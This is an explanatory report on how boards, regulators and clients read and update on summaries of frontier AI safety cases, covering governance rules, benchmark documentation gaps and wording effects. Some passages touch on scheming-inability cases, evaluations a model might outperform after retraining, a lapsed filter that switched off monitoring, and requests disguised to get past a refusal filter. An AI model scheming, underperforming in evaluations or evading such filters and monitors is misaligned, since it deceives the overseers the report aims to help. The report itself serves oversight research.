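# How non-expert overseers interpret and update on AI safety case summaries

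## Safety cases, their summaries and the people who decide on them

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and rail have written safety cases for decades, and since 2024 developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have begun to adopt the method. A full case can be long, and checking it takes specialist knowledge, so the directors, officials and customers who have to act on it usually read a summary instead. This may be a board paper, a system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) or sometimes a single page. Very little research directly examines how such readers interpret a summary and how far it changes their minds, though a good deal is indirectly relevant.

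A director of an AI company might have two pages and an hour to decide whether the company may release a new model. The pages contain the conclusion that the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk, some test results, and a sentence saying that reviewers raised concerns and the safety team dealt with them. She cannot rerun the tests, and a proper review takes far longer than an hour. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review of a public safety case for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six people with technical backgrounds each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly 600 hours in total, and still had basic questions about the case's scope when they finished.

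The director is a non-expert overseer, someone who has authority over an AI system but cannot personally check the technical argument for its safety. Even a capable director who has run a software company for twenty years may be unable to tell whether a particular hacking test was hard enough. She has to rely on other people's understanding, which can be reasonable if she has good grounds for doing so.

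### The parts of a safety case

A safety case must explain why its evidence is enough to show that a system is safe, unlike a file of test results or a checklist of good practice. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) treat a system as unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The case must also state the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and with what safeguards.

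*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the remaining parts by setting out how a developer could argue that a model is unable to make cyberattacks much easier. This kind of "inability" argument no longer fits the strongest models, so it serves here only as an illustration. For those models, a developer would have to argue that safeguards work or that the model can be trusted not to use its abilities.

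The top-level claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test this claim directly, so the template splits it into sub-claims, one covering conventional attacks and another covering novel ones. It divides the conventional branch into specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one scenario, a technically minded person with no security training uses the model to find or exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The sub-claim for this scenario is that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of skill.

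An argument connects a claim to what supports it. Goemans and colleagues mainly use two kinds. Decomposition breaks a broad claim into narrower ones, and it works only if the narrower claims together cover everything in the broad one. Substitution replaces something hard to observe with something easier. For example, a developer cannot watch the model attack a real power station, so it tests the model on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. The developer then treats poor scores as evidence of poor real-world ability. This is sound only if the exercises resemble real attacks closely enough, which the template lists as a separate claim that needs its own support.

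The evidence is at the bottom. Here it would be a result such as "the model did not score above the apprentice baseline", together with records showing that the evaluators tried seriously to draw out the model's full ability.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Goemans and colleagues list several for their own template. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model happens to be bad at. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer never thinks to test for them. A hostile state might have private data that it could use to train the model to perform better than it did for the evaluators. In the branch on novel attacks, the developer relies on monitoring after release, but harm could occur faster than the monitors can respond. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work in the older field of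 safety assurance, also object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the claim about novel attacks rests directly on pieces of evidence, with no argument to explain why they are sufficient.

A developer can answer a defeater by changing the system, gathering more evidence or narrowing the claim, but some doubts will remain. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that there will generally be some doubt about whether a monitor can catch a type of attack that does not yet exist. A remaining doubt properly counts as a residual doubt only when someone has assessed its risk, told the people concerned and accepted the risk as tolerable. In the Gemini case, DeepMind listed defeaters and maintained that its conclusion would still hold for the near future, but the external reviewers found neither an estimate of the risks nor a reason for accepting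 them, so they considered the doubts unresolved. A director who reads in a summary that "remaining risks are acceptable" cannot tell whether anyone assessed those risks, and she may be the person whose acceptance is being assumed.

### How the method reached frontier AI

Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally meant following set design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that a company could follow every rule without thinking through how its whole system might fail. Safety cases made the developer responsible for that analysis, and the practice spread to aerospace, defence, software and self-driving vehicles.

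Safety cases arrived quickly in frontier AI. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced a programme of safety case research in August 2024, published the cyber template that November, and released papers in February 2025 on using safety cases to implement developers' safety frameworks, which are company policies for managing the risks of their models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written safety cases into their frameworks.

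There is disagreement over how much of the older industries' experience AI developers adopted along with the term "safety case". Feakins and colleagues write that engineers in those industries start the case when they start the design and keep revising it until the system is retired. AI developers tend to write theirs at the end and to argue, in effect, that the model is safe to release because tests found nothing alarming. On this view, aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and the test flight is one check among many. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", an exercise that produces little more than a reassuring document.

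Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in the older industries that use them. Such evidence is hard to gather when accidents are rare. Most practitioners think the method is effective, but some critics hold that it gives a false sense of assurance because adequate cases are difficult to write and review. The use of a method from nuclear power is therefore a weak reason to believe a safety case's conclusion.

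### Boards, regulators and clients

Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which a developer produces the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker receives it. The decision-maker may be a board, a regulator or a client, and their positions differ considerably.

A board approves release or withholds approval. Because it sits at the top of the company, it can in principle ask for the full case, the raw results, a second review or a delay, but in practice boards often have a smaller role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' published frameworks, found that only three had oversight by a board-level risk committee. OpenAI's framework lets the board reverse a decision, but in most of the companies the chief executive kept wide discretion over whether to go ahead.

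A regulator permits an activity or intervenes in it, and the law determines what it can demand. Nuclear operators, petrochemical installations and railways need a regulator to approve their safety case before they receive a licence. Buhl and colleagues also describe lighter arrangements a government could choose for AI. Developers might have to submit safety cases to an authority that cannot refuse release, or the authority might use the case afterwards to judge whether a developer had been negligent. A regulator sometimes reviews the case as well as deciding on it, so the official who signs may have specialist colleagues to ask. But at a British workshop that Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite, regulators from several industries reported that they were short of technical staff and struggled to recruit people with a background in AI.

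A client representative accepts or rejects a system on behalf of the organisation that will buy or use it. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for all the equipment it acquires, but customers of AI companies are in a weaker position. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants a frontier model to write code for them. To argue that the robots will remain safe, RobotCorp would need a safety case for the model that it could build into its own, and frontier developers do not currently make such cases available. RobotCorp's representative can ask for one and can decline to buy. The representative also knows better than the developer where the code will run and whom a faulty robot could hurt.

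The same sentence in a summary can therefore be much more useful to one overseer than to another. The claim "no unacceptable cyber risk" is central to a board's decision about public release, but it gives RobotCorp almost no information about whether a robot arm will stop when someone steps in front of it.

### Updating and Bayes' rule

Each of these people has some opinion of the system before reading and perhaps a different one afterwards. Updating means changing one's estimate of how likely something is after receiving evidence. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size that the change ought to have. In terms of odds it reads:

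posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a reader gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds she should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the director puts the odds that the model lacks a dangerous hacking skill at 3 to 1, and then sees a pass (a test result in which the skill was not found). If a pass has a 90% chance of appearing when the model lacks the skill and a 30% chance when the model has it, the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying her prior odds by 3 gives posterior odds of 9 to 1, which raises her confidence from 75% to 90%.

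The size of the update in this example depends on the 30% chance that a dangerous model would also have passed. If that chance were also 90%, the ratio would be 1 and the pass should not change her view. The external reviewers of the Gemini case similarly asked whether each body of evidence was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They left numbers out of the main text of their report because the probabilities were too subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the real disagreement was over whether the tests measured the right thing. They used verbal grades instead, and judged that the results gave moderate support to claims about the test tasks but only weak support to claims about deployment. For a real AI safety case, then, Bayes' rule can show whether evidence supports a claim and roughly how strongly, but it can seldom give an exact figure.

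It is much more exact in an experiment, where the researchers control the evidence. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, asked officials, aid staff and researchers to spread probability over the possible effects of a development programme, showed them study results, and asked again. For a quantity of this kind the rule takes another form:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (reported result − old estimate)

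Here k is the variance of the reader's old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the reported result. The more precise the study, the larger k is and the further the reader should move her estimate towards the result. A reader who moves the same distance for a precise study and a noisy one is making a mistake, whatever she believed at the outset.

Researchers use Bayes' rule as a benchmark because it lets them judge how people use evidence without first settling whose starting opinion was better. This is useful for safety summaries because readers will start from different opinions, some of them well founded, and it may be years before anyone learns who was right. In Vivalt and Coville's data, policymakers began with higher and more confident expectations than researchers did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they misused new evidence.

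The rule describes some people's behaviour better than others'. In *Belief updating*, Barron tested people on purely financial questions and found that they came close to the rule on average, but with large differences between individuals. The average is therefore a poor guide to how one director, or a board of eight, will update.

The rule also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Two directors could both arrive at 90% and vote in opposite ways, because one finds a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous hacking tool intolerable and the other thinks the model's benefits justify it. Goemans and colleagues treat the threshold as a normative matter to be decided outside the safety case, taking the benefits into account. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative threshold of a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more, a number that correct updating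 could not produce. Studies of updating measure only how well readers weigh the evidence, and a reader can do that badly and still reach a defensible decision, or do it well and reach one that others reject.

### What researchers have and have not tested

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives real directors or regulators a summary of an AI safety case, records their beliefs before and after, and compares the change with what the evidence warranted. A search of the preprint server where most AI research appears found none as of December 2026, though it could have missed a study in a management, law or psychology journal.

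A few experiments have tested how people read documents about AI. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to this report's question. It gave 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public either a one-page card or a full report on the risks and benefits of an AI system, and asked them to write an email for or against it. With the card, all three groups worked faster and wrote better emails, which the researchers graded on how well they used the document. But the systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car-park camera that reads number plates. The study is good evidence that a short format helps people argue for or against a system, but it did not measure whether their beliefs moved by the right amount.

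Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, compared how people read unquantified statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Laypeople took them to be more general and more credible than most scientists did, and two language models rated them higher still. "The model does not assist attackers" has the same grammatical form, so the finding plausibly extends to safety summaries, including those that a language model drafts. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which explicit labels warned people that an AI system tended to flatter its users. The labels lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and had limited effect on how far people followed the system's advice. This suggests that an overseer who says a caveat made her more cautious may still decide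 much as she would have without it.

Researchers have also run experiments with real officials, but on other subjects. Vivalt and Coville questioned 162 of the 526 eligible people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, during breaks. Participants changed their views more in response to good news than bad, and paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Many were programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. Vivalt and Coville consider this group important because more senior officials often lack the time to read research and depend on briefings from people like these. The director is in a similar position to those senior officials. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors and other officials changed their beliefs when they learned research findings. The participants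 in both studies are similar to the readers of safety case summaries, but the material they were given is different. A development study reports an effect with a margin of error, whereas a safety summary often reports only that a model passed.

The largest body of experiments comes from medicine, courts, climate change and intelligence analysis. Much of the evidence on questions such as wording and repetition has to come from these experiments, but their findings do not automatically apply to AI safety cases. For example, Vivalt and Coville found that development officials update more on good news than on bad, but Barron did not find this effect in financial judgements. In the climate experiment that The Living Library's *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change* summarises, people who firmly believed in man-made warming updated more on unexpectedly bad news. No single one of these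 results justifies assuming that a director will give too much or too little weight to a reassuring test result.

Finally, some proposals have not been tested on decision-makers. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend a graphic for executives that shows the quality of the evidence and of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and a confidence figure. They say such graphics need formal evaluation, including a randomised trial, but they did not run one. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a system for reporting AI test results with a separate view for policy readers, and refined it through interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff. Such interviews can reveal what readers want from a page, but not how well they use it to make judgements. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues make the most direct proposal, which is to have decision-makers show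 that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They wrote tests for the RobotCorp scenario, but nobody has taken them yet.

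## What boards, regulators and clients are given to read

### Boards

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, directors usually receive the main safety document after management has approved it. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, on which colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then send the report, their decisions and the internal feedback to the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect most of the directors, receives the same documents.

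The policy requires the board's approval only when Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead largely because its models add little to a danger that other developers create anyway. Otherwise the directors receive a report but don't vote on it. They presumably keep a board's ordinary powers, including the power to replace the chief executive. The Trust can remove the directors it elects, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, 2026). Using any of these powers would be a much bigger step than withholding approval.

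According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is known as an AI researcher, so both are probably close to the kind of reader this report is about.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long, including an executive summary of about four pages. The chapter on misalignment (the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) has the parts of a safety case, although Anthropic does not call it one. It makes eight main claims, breaks some of them into sub-claims and lists limitations. It expresses the strength of each claim in words. One main claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". The four sub-claims under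 it are worded more weakly, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". This can be sound reasoning, since several modest reasons can add up to a strong one if they are largely independent, but a director who reads only the summary has no good way to tell whether they are.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. Each new model comes with a system card, and the company must also publish a separate risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed publicly. For other releases, a director may be relying on a Risk Report that is several months old and describes earlier models.

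Directors also receive some information that does not go through the people who write the report. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and the board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, substantiated or not. The company must tell the board promptly if a substantiated breach involves a material safety risk.

OpenAI gives its board more power to stop a release but is less specific about what the board will read. Under its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, staff report on a model's capabilities and safeguards to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The board can reverse that decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and information, but the framework does not name a document that the committee must receive before each release. When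 OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could require further safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release. The committee still depends on management to tell it when a release may need to be halted.

### What a report can omit

Anthropic decides what to remove from the public version of its Risk Report. Its policy lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as grounds, but the list is not exhaustive. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for it. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted text and could object if the public version were misleading.

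Outside review is compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so directors may well read it without an outside opinion. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the outside review first.

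A more difficult problem is that the people who write a summary may not know about a failure. Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says the main disclosure in the August report was that filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. In that time, 133 million exchanges passed through without them. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* (2026) explains that a setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the monitoring systems received nothing. Anthropic later used another model to check the exchanges, and it flagged 1,197. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the system. Staff read those 62 and found no clear malicious use, but the company concluded that other undiscovered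 problems of this sort were more likely than it had thought.

The gap already existed when Anthropic published its previous Risk Report in February 2026. According to a Russian news article, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the February report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so even a director who read it carefully would have found nothing about them to question. The article also describes an unusual feature of the August report, a review of the misalignment chapter by Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's own models. The review rated the chapter as mostly candid but objected that one passage was more reassuring than the full record justified and that the chapter left out the most informative incident. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published it.

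Clubic reports that the model had access to much of the company's internal messaging, confidential documents and source code, and finished its review in 24 minutes. Few directors could search that much material themselves. But the company being assessed had trained the reviewer, and the chapter it reviewed was about whether such models can be trusted. A favourable verdict was fairly likely whether or not the chapter was candid, so it should change a reader's view only a little. The specific complaints deserve more weight because they went against the company's interest and pointed to facts that people with access could check.

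Officials and customers may learn about a document this long only from the news. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), itself a summary of another outlet's article, reports that Anthropic raised its rating of one risk from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It describes the category as smaller hazards, such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems. This appears to be the category Anthropic calls misalignment in high-stakes settings, which its policy defines as sabotage that could substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe. Clubic instead reports a change in the rating for chemical and biological weapons, from "very low" to "low but not negligible". Both ratings may well have risen, but someone who read just one of these articles would miss the other change.

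### Regulators

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the Act's main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the Act relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, but gives public bodies powers to check their claims.

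The documents that SB 53 requires in full are mostly about procedure, and the Act accepts summaries of the risk assessments themselves. A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The Act does not require the developer to hand over the full assessments routinely.

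Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could compare the two versions. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These rules discourage lying, but an accurate summary can still omit the result that would have worried an expert.

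In the European Union, the regulator receives much more. Developers can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory must give the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how the company decided to proceed. It must also include random samples of inputs and outputs from the tests, and any available reports by independent evaluators. This comes close to requiring a safety case. The AI Office receives the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions, but the public may get only a summary.

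| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Company's safety framework | Published, with redactions allowed | Unredacted to the AI Office; public summary where needed |
| Risks of a newly released model | Published summary of assessments and results | Full Model Report to the AI Office; public summary where needed |
| Serious incidents | Report to the Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

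An official in Brussels can therefore look at examples of what a model did in a test, while an official in Sacramento may have a paragraph saying that the company ran the test and was satisfied. But having the full document does not give anyone the ability to check it. British regulators report a shortage of technical staff, and regulators elsewhere may well have the same problem. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues likewise argue that California will need to become better able to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

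People also disagree about how much the required frameworks commit companies to. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that this second document is weaker and contains nothing binding on how Anthropic deploys models internally. If Calvin is right, a regulator who reads only the compliance document will get a poor idea of what the company has promised elsewhere.

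Britain has no equivalent law. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), records that the government has not introduced the binding rules on leading developers that it promised in 2024. The AI Security Institute tests new models before and after release but relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. In *Guardrails for Growth*, published in November 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims among ten critical weaknesses. Developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the committee heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, so two firms could both report that a model is within acceptable limits but mean different things.

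The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee wants a new regulator, separate from the Institute, with powers to require independent verification and to delay or prohibit deployment. Under the proposals, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the Institute would supply the technical evidence. None of this is law yet, so a British official who receives a company's safety summary in late 2026 has no general legal power to demand the safety case behind it.

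The US government has also relied on promises from AI companies. In September 2026, the heads of leading companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that they committed to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. The standards are voluntary, although President Trump called them "morally binding".

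The first deadlines followed on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX as the companies involved. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have its own staff team and an outside audit firm checking the safety of its models, and by 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for internal controls. Each will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the January date to review its compliance. The committee could be reviewing compliance with standards the company has only just adopted, with an auditor who has been in place for about a month. The announced dates also don't settle whether directors will see the auditor's full findings or management's account of them, which would considerably affect the review's independence.

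### Clients

A company that buys access to a frontier model usually has to make its own case that its product is safe. In other safety-critical industries, the supplier of a part provides a safety case for it, or at least the information needed to include the part in a larger safety case. Frontier developers don't supply component safety cases. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues illustrated what this means for a customer in their August 2026 RobotCorp example.

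RobotCorp's chief executive wants to use a coding agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. The firm already has a safety case for code written by humans. It now needs to show that the agent would add at most a very low risk of physical injury, and that losses from faulty code would stay below $10 million. Google DeepMind had published a case arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). The team tried to use this as the component case.

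Google DeepMind's safety case did not fit RobotCorp's situation, for three reasons. Google DeepMind wrote it for use inside Google, where it could assume certain oversight was in place, and a customer who buys the model does not get that oversight with it. The case also addressed severe harm, which its external reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times what RobotCorp could tolerate. Finally, the case still had unresolved defeaters. The first two problems would remain even if the published argument were flawless. A client representative who read in a summary that the model "cannot cause severe harm through scheming" could easily miss both, because that sentence leaves out where the model is running and how much harm counts as severe.

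The team responded by narrowing the decision. It first limited the proposal from general use across RobotCorp to a coding agent for the product development team, and added controls around the agent. Later it asked only whether the firm should invest in more controls and evidence, not whether to deploy. The resulting claim would cover three months, and if the team moved to a newer version of the model, the agent would need fresh validation before it could resume merging code into the product. A client with only a published system card would have to do all this work itself.

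Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that developers state the conditions under which their safety claims hold and what customers must do to maintain them. Developers should also describe how the model can fail and publish capability results in a form that customers can use to decide how strong their own controls must be. Standards for industrial electronics, cars and railways already have similar arrangements. The most useful document for a customer would be a case that the model lacks the dangerous ability wherever it runs, but such a case is unlikely to be possible for the strongest systems. A case that the model is too well aligned to cause harm in any setting would serve the same purpose, but the team knew of none.

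Four people carried out this exercise over twelve weeks, with support from a team leader and the developer of the method they were trying out. They invented RobotCorp's requirements and interviewed no customers, so the exercise cannot show how often real firms run into the problem or whether large customers get better information under confidential contracts. But the mismatch is easy to verify from the published case, and it should affect any customer that tolerates less harm than Google or has weaker oversight.

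### Published test results

Without a component case, a client has to rely heavily on published test scores, and boards and officials see many of the same scores. Reuel and colleagues used their Evaluation Cards system to examine how well a large part of the public record is documented. They covered 101,955 results from 30 organisations, spanning 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The system checked whether each result came with the information needed to repeat it, who had reported it, and whether other parties had obtained a similar score.

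It found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one item from a minimal list of what someone would need to rerun the test. (Reuel and colleagues counted each combination of model, benchmark and metric once, which gave 50,461 results.) For an ordinary test, the list contains only the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Either can affect the score. If evaluators set the length limit too low, a model may run out of space halfway through a hacking exercise, and the published failure will look like a lack of ability. For tests in which the model acts as an agent over many steps, the list also includes the evaluation plan and the limits placed on the attempt, and these were missing every time. Even an expert hired by an overseer could not reproduce most of these results from the public record.

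For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and third parties had reported, developers supplied on average 0.0% of the basic settings, while third parties supplied 16.6%. The median benchmark's documentation contained 10.7% of the information that the system checks for, or about three of 28 fields. The 28 fields include what the test is supposed to measure and its known limitations, which non-specialists need even more than experts do.

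For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. A reader of such a score has no second measurement to compare it with, so an error or a favourable choice of settings could go unnoticed. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones, but only 0.8% on safety benchmarks, where independent reporting is more common. This is somewhat reassuring for readers of safety summaries, but a test of whether a model can break into a computer network is much like the agent benchmarks, where developers more often supply the only figure.

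When several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of groups (94 of 181). A summary could easily misuse this figure to suggest that half of all AI test scores are unreliable, which would be wrong. Among all the pairs of model and benchmark that more than one party had reported, only 7.2% showed a difference that large. The threshold also ignores chance variation between runs, and two laboratories may have used different settings for good reasons. But if a company treats a score of 50% as the danger level and reports that its model reached 47%, a difference of this size could put the same model above 50% at another laboratory, and the board would see only the company's number.

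The audit covers public benchmark results, over-represents English-language tests and frontier-scale models, and provides little evidence about the specialised tests described in a confidential risk report. It also relies on structured data, so a setting that a developer mentions only in the text of a system card may count as missing. An overseer can still use the gaps as a list of questions for whoever supplied the score: who ran the test, how long the model was allowed to work, what the test leaves out, and whether anyone else has obtained the same result. The Evaluation Cards system has a plain-language view for policy readers that points out some of these gaps, while an ordinary summary usually gives the score without mentioning them.

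## What shortening a safety case removes and what it makes easier

Whoever ran the test leaves some of the gaps in a published test score. Others appear later, inside the company, as each author rewrites a colleague's finding for a busier reader. An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone writing a false sentence.

### One finding in four documents

A developer wants to release version 2.1 of a model with a filter that blocks suspicious requests before they reach the model. Over two weeks in March, testers send the system 400 requests for help with attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and turbines.

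The testers' report gives the version number and the dates. It also records that the filter was on and that every request was in English and fitted into one message. The system refused 388 of the 400 requests (97%). In most of the 12 failures, the tester had disguised the attack as routine maintenance.

The safety case turns this into a claim: "Version 2.1, with the filter on, refuses at least 90% of single-message requests for help with attacks on industrial control systems." It lists two defeaters. Attackers might disguise their requests better than the testers did, or spread an attack over several harmless-looking messages, which nobody tried. It also limits the claim to the period before 30 September, or until someone changes the model or the filter.

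The executive summary reads, "In testing, the model and its safeguards refused 97% of requests for help with cyberattacks. Reviewers raised concerns about disguised requests, which the safety team has addressed." On the board's slide, this becomes, "The model refuses harmful requests. Cyber risk: acceptable."

| | Test report | Safety case | Executive summary | Board slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
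| Model version | 2.1 | 2.1 | Missing | Missing |
| Test conditions | One type of attack, English, single messages | One type of attack, single messages | "In testing" | Missing |
| Safeguards assumed | Filter on | Filter on | "Its safeguards" | Missing |
| Defeaters | Disguised requests among the failures | Better disguises; attacks over several messages | "Concerns", now "addressed" | Missing |
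| Period of validity | Test dates only | To 30 September or next change | Missing | Missing |

The safety case leaves out one test condition, the language of the requests, but adds the expiry date and the untested kind of attack. Most of the misleading changes come in the next step, the executive summary. There, the 97% seems to cover cyberattacks in general, and the precise figure may make this broader claim look well supported. The word "addressed" also hides the fact that one kind of attack wasn't tested.

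Suppose in October the company proposes to offer version 2.2 to business customers, who may switch the filter off. A director who remembers only the slide has no reason to object. If she had the safety case, she could see that its claim expired in September and covers neither the new version nor a system without the filter. Such changes can also happen without a proposal to the board, as happened when Anthropic's biological weapons filters lapsed.

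Authors also leave out a great deal when they shorten their own studies. Abiola, Nepogodiev and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, scored the abstracts of 651 randomised trials in surgery against a checklist of what such an abstract should report. The average was 9.06 points out of 25. Journals limit the length of abstracts, so nobody would expect full marks, but a surgeon who reads only the abstract will often lack details she needs to judge the trial.

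### Generics

"The model refuses harmful requests" is a generic, a statement about a whole category with no quantity such as "most" or "97%", so the reader has to supply one. A few exceptions don't clearly make a generic false, just as "dogs have four legs" is still considered true even though some dogs have three. Whoever wrote the slide could therefore defend the sentence after a failure, even if every director had understood it to mean that the model almost always refuses.

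Peters and colleagues measured how far readers differ over such sentences. They took 18 conclusions from psychology and medical journals and wrote three versions of each, one as a generic, one in the past tense, and one with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". The readers were 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. The researchers also collected 50 sets of responses from each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Both the readers and the models rated how widely a conclusion applied and how credible it was, on five-point scales.

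| Rating of generics compared with laypeople | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

The differences between people are modest, at most about half a point, but they matter for safety summaries because a specialist may write a generic with a narrow meaning in mind and a director may read it more broadly. Experts from outside the sciences did not differ significantly from laypeople, so a degree in another subject may not help much, although there were too few of these experts to settle the question.

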